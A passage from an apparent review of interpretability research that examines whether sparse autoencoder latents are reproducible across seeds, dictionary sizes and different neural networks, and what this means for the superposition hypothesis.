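Bricken and colleagues also asked whether matching latents do the same thing in both models. They first compared each latent's direct effects on the probability of every possible next token, and these often differed between the models. The activations of the two Arabic script latents had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects had a correlation of only 0.23. For another pair, which responded to an abbreviation for a scientific journal, the activations had a correlation of 0.98 but the effects were negatively correlated.

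Most of the disagreement may not matter, because it concerned tokens that were already very unlikely. In the journal example, both latents strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their effects on all other tokens looked like interference. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each latent's activation by its effect on the token that actually came next, pairs with similar activations mostly had similar weighted scores. The models therefore also use the latents in similar ways, which makes it less likely that the latents only reflect patterns in the text.

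Later studies extended the comparison to larger models but mostly did not compare latents with neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, and Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B. They paired latents by their activations, then checked whether the directions of the paired latents were arranged similarly in both models. One measure was SVCCA, which keeps the main directions of variation in each model's set and finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the two sets.

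The arrangements were much more alike than for random pairings. For 24 pairs of latents related to emotions, SVCCA was 0.83 between a middle layer of each Pythia model, compared with an average of 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For 228 pairs related to time, it was 0.59, compared with 0.05. But for countries in the Gemma models, it was 0.39, compared with 0.17, which was not significant by the paper's criterion.

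This is good evidence that different language models arrange some of the same concepts similarly. It doesn't show that latents match better than neurons, because the baseline was random pairing. The scores also depended on which pairs Lan and colleagues kept. They discarded latents that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or the end of a text, and pairs with none of their top tokens in common. In one pair of layers, excluding latents that shared a partner raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35. Random pairs also scored higher in smaller groups, so the raw scores of different concepts aren't directly comparable.

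*Towards Universality* (2024) found that most latents were similar even between a transformer and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. It also warns that SAEs recover only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss might differ between models. These missed features seem the most likely to differ between training runs with different seeds.

### Whether sparse codes match too easily

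A larger dictionary gives each latent more possible partners. Bricken and colleagues chose the best match from 4,096 latents but from only 512 neurons. If the candidates' correlations were random noise around zero, eight times as many candidates would raise the highest correlation by only about 15%, far too little to explain the difference between 0.46 and 0.72. The effect could be larger for real latents, because SAEs often split one broad feature into several narrower ones, so the extra candidates may include many that nearly match.

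Chance matches are a more serious problem for rare latents. Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models, whose SAEs had 32,768 latents each. If a latent were active on only one of those tokens, and every latent in the other model were also active on one random token, there would be about a two-thirds chance that at least one of them matched it perfectly. For latents active on three random tokens, the best match would typically share one token and correlate at about 0.33. Not all actual latents are this rare, but the calculation shows why correlations between sparse codes need many inputs. *SharedSAE* partly guards against chance matches by requiring both latents in its separately trained control to be active at least ten times.

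Two SAEs can also agree because they make the same mistake. In the example with dogs and other animals, both networks might store "animal" and "dog", and training would push both SAEs to replace them with "dog" and "other animal". The latents would then match perfectly without being the networks' features. A high match shows that the procedure gives reproducible results, but not that it has found what each network represents.

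Shared inputs can also produce agreement. Bricken and colleagues found that smaller dictionaries contained many latents that each responded to a single token. Two networks given the same text might both yield such latents even if they had learned little else in common. Comparing SAEs trained on two untrained networks with different seeds would show how much of the match comes from the inputs and the SAEs alone.

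Shi and colleagues mention another reason for caution, which is that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Those evaluations do not measure agreement between networks, but the finding suggests a stronger control than an SAE with random weights. Researchers could hold the directions near their random starting values in both SAEs, train everything else as usual, and measure how well the latents match.

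SAEs can also understate the agreement between networks, because they introduce differences of their own. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that when two SAEs were trained on the same language model with different seeds, fewer than 4% of their latents had a unique close match in direction. It attributes this to the many equivalent ways of splitting activations into sparse parts. A low match between the latents of two networks may therefore come entirely from the SAEs, so we can interpret it only by comparing it with the match between two SAEs trained on the same network.

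## Whether there is one feature set to recover

The first premise of the superposition argument is that two networks encode largely the same features, which assumes that each network has a definite set of features to compare. One way to test this assumption is to train two SAEs on the same network from different seeds. Both train on the same activations, so if there is one feature set and SAEs recover it, their latents should match.

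### Two SAEs on one network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one pairing of latents twice, first using the cosines between their encoder directions, which determine what activates each latent, and then using the cosines between their decoder directions. Only 42% of latents counted as shared, meaning that they had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7.

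In Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. This may have more to do with the size of the SAEs than the size of the model, because larger SAEs also agreed less on Pythia-160M. Agreement fell when more latents were active per input and rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If all latents were equally easy to find, each with a 42% chance of appearing in any other SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So there seem to be some latents that most SAEs find and many that hardly any other SAE finds.

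Many of the unmatched latents had clear interpretations. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. That seems right, but the model might still have definite features, with each SAE finding a different part of a very large set.

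### The effect of dictionary size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues varied dictionary size instead of the seed. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT2-small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

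Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest sparse autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Small autoencoders therefore miss some features altogether.

Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Training for sparse codes can merge features, as in the earlier example with "animal" and "dog", and a larger dictionary has room for more of these combinations. For instance, it can have a latent for blue squares instead of separate latents for colours and shapes.

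To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into parts that included science, famous people and German. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. Their evidence that the lists are incomplete is fairly direct, but their evidence that the features can be divided is weaker. The meta-SAE is trained to favor sparse codes, like any other SAE, and it leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, so the parts it finds may be no more basic than the latents it divides.

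### A yardstick for comparing networks

SAEs trained on two networks with identical features should agree roughly as much as two SAEs trained on the same network. If SAEs on different networks share 40% of their latents, there is little sign that the networks' features differ when SAEs on the same network share only 42%, but the features probably differ when SAEs on the same network share 90%.

The two comparisons must use the same kind of SAE and the same measure of agreement. Paulo and Belrose compared directions, but both comparisons would have to use the latents' activations if the networks have different mixtures.

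Using the overlap between SAEs trained on the same network as a baseline can make different networks look more alike than they are. Suppose each network has 1,000 common features, which every SAE finds, and 9,000 rare ones, of which each SAE finds a random 1,000. Two SAEs trained on the same network then share all the common features and about 111 of the rare ones, or 56% of their latents. If a second network has the same common features but entirely different rare ones, SAEs trained on the two networks share 50%. The overlap between networks is then 90% of the overlap within one, even though the networks share only a tenth of their features.

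Comparing common and rare latents separately would help. In this example, agreement on rare latents is 11% within a network and zero across networks.

### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how reproducible each latent is. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, defined as a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the original. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

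On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half were stable and a tenth unstable, which leaves almost 40% in between. The shares depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
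| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but gave the worst reconstructions. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but with the main TopK setup that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Stable latents contributed more to the reconstruction than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the unstable group was active about 1.6 times as often in total. Yet removing the unstable group hardly changed the variance explained, while removing the stable group lowered it substantially. When they put these reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing the stable group also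 harmed its next-token predictions much more than removing the unstable group.

Judging by short descriptions written by a language model, unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to how words are used. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones.

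Gerasimov and colleagues have some evidence that the unstable latents aren't noise. They built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief tuning, these SAEs explained about as much variance as ordinary SAEs, but the tuning had moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

Unstable latents matter more to the superposition argument than their small effect suggests, because SAEs seem to recover rare features least reliably, and rare features are the ones best suited to superposition. The evidence for a definite feature set is therefore weakest for rare features, which the argument most depends on.

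A control experiment gives the premise more support. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the descriptions of the latents could still score well. The stability therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned in training, not just on the SAE procedure and the shared text.

### When only the subspace is recoverable

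Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but their directions came from roughly the same region in every SAE. A subspace fitted to one SAE's unstable latents captured another's almost as well. In sets of equal size, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the GPT-2 layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones.

This overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because any 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of a random direction's squared length on average. A more specific result is that a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked about as well on the other SAEs.

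Gerasimov and colleagues propose that SAEs can find the region but learn different axes within it. To show this, they constructed 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features.

TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly from every seed. A latent in the plane reappeared in another SAE only about 25% of the time. This is no better than chance, since two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 about that often. But the SAEs recovered the plane itself much better than chance.

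The 20 features in the plane are hard to identify because they share only two dimensions. If each input contains eight of the 100 features chosen at random, about half of the inputs contain two or more of these 20. The activation in the plane is only their sum, which is two numbers, and many combinations of the 20 give nearly the same sum. An SAE can therefore cover the plane with different directions and lose little accuracy.

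The activations still contained information about the 20 features. Gerasimov and colleagues took the inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, removed the well-recovered features from the activations, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's latents had been. This method isn't practical, because it requires knowing how many features to look for, but it shows that latents can be unstable even when there is a definite set of features.

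Latents thus show the same pattern that Li and colleagues described for neurons in 2015, in which subspaces are shared but individual units do not match. The seed's choice of mixture cannot be the reason here, because both SAEs analyse the same network. The low-rank model gives a possible reason, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real network.

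### Making latents more reproducible

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to reduce the effect of the seed by penalising the squared size of the SAE's weights. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds and used nearly the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. The penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents (those that had not collapsed during training) from under 2% to about 35%.

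However, most latents had collapsed. In the SAE that Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, only 1,699 remained. If 35% of these were shared, that is about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of reproducible latents rose much less than the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a more suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with a smaller one trained without the penalty.

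Without the penalty, agreement between SAEs was under 2% in this study, compared with 42% in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, although both studies used small Pythia models. Agreement rates from one study therefore can't safely be used to judge results in another.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether latents could steer Pythia-70M. They added a latent's direction to the model's activations while it generated text, and another language model judged whether the text had moved towards the concept the latent was supposed to represent. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. These rates exclude latents without a usable description, including 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE. They also scored each SAE separately, so we can't tell from these results whether two matched latents have the same effect.

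### Whether latents that look alike act alike

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested matched latents directly in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired each latent with its best match in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the first latent's contribution from the layer and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the second latent.

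A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. The results were:

| Model and layer | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed | Passing share of close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAEs | 2,016 | 1,790 | 89% |

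Every pair that passed had cosines above 0.7 for both its encoder and decoder directions, but many pairs with such cosines failed. As a control, Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, and none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. So latents with similar directions often act alike, while other latents almost never do.

A formula for the difference between two latents' contributions at the layer helps explain the failures:

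error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the latents' activations agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two latents are always active together at the same strength, then r and ρ are both 1 and the error is 2 − 2c. At a cosine of 0.7 the error is 0.6, which is above the limit of 0.25. To meet that limit, the latents would need a cosine of at least 0.875.

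The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore quite lenient if we want matched latents to be interchangeable. Li found that the error at the layer predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

Another of Li's results limits how much we can conclude from reproducible subspaces. Li tested whether a weighted sum of the other SAE's latents could reproduce the effect of an unmatched latent, as we might expect if the two SAEs expressed the same content along different axes. In each setting, at most 11 of the pairs without close directions passed, possibly because a latent is active only on certain inputs, and a sum with fixed weights may not reproduce that pattern even if it can match the latent's direction. Two SAEs can therefore cover the same subspace without any combination of latents in one acting like a given latent in the other.

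These experiments used image models and SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while most of the work on unstable latents used TopK SAEs on language models. Li's test would be worth repeating on TopK SAEs trained on language models. It would also be worth repeating across two networks, where it could use the change in the networks' final predictions.

### Equal performance with different features

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that if equally good models have identical features, superposition can't be a complete theory of how networks represent features. This gives a theoretical reason to doubt that such models have identical features.

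The argument starts from scaling laws, which predict a language model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. For a fixed number of parameters, the loss depends only weakly on whether the model is deep and narrow or shallow and wide. A model with L layers of width d has roughly d²L parameters, so two differently shaped models can have the same number:

| | Model A | Model B |
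|---|---|---|
| Width of each layer | d | 2d |
| Layers | L | L/4 |
| Parameters | d²L | d²L |
| Neurons in total | dL | dL/2 |
| Features per neuron, if both learn F features | F/(dL) | 2F/(dL) |

Both models should reach about the same loss, so Katta assumes that they learn the same F features. Model B has half as many neurons, so it has to fit twice as many features on each one. According to Katta, compressed sensing implies that the sparsity of the features determines how many there are per neuron, so model B's features would have to be sparser. But sparsity depends on the data, which are the same for both models. Either the models learn different features, or superposition is only part of the explanation.

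The weakest step is the use of compressed sensing. It gives the minimum number of neurons, and therefore a maximum number of features per neuron, not the number a network must have. If each feature is present with probability p, the maximum is some constant times

1 / (p × ln(1/p))

Ignoring the constant, the limit is about 22 features per neuron if each feature is present on one input in a hundred, and about 145 if each is present on one in a thousand. If model A has 5 features per neuron and model B has 10, both are well below the limit, so there is no contradiction.

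The argument also assumes that each feature belongs to one layer, but a transformer's skip connections can carry a feature through many layers. If all F features were present in every layer, model A would have F/d features per neuron and model B, the wider model, would have half as many, so model B would have less superposition, not more.

Katta could reply that networks probably use all the room they have, since a spare neuron could always store another useful feature. In that case, model B should have learned fewer features, and its equal loss would need an explanation. The explanation may be that networks run out of room to compute features before they run out of room to store them, so storage would not be the limit in either model. Shi and colleagues describe a result of this kind for certain families of logical tasks, where a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers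 than a layer needs to store them.

Alternatively, the models may share only some of their features. Suppose a feature's importance falls slowly with its rank r, as 1/r^1.1. A model with the million most important features then captures only an extra 1.7% of the total importance compared with a model with the top 500,000. If importance falls faster, as 1/r², the difference is less than one part in a million. Two models could therefore have nearly the same loss even if one had twice as many features as the other.

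Katta's argument does not apply to partial sharing because it requires the features to be identical. The superposition argument just needs the features to be largely the same across networks that differ only in their seeds. These networks have the same shape, so they can have the same number of features per neuron.

But the same calculation shows that equal performance is poor evidence for a shared feature set. Two training runs could learn the same 500,000 important features but different sets of 500,000 rare ones, and still have almost the same loss.
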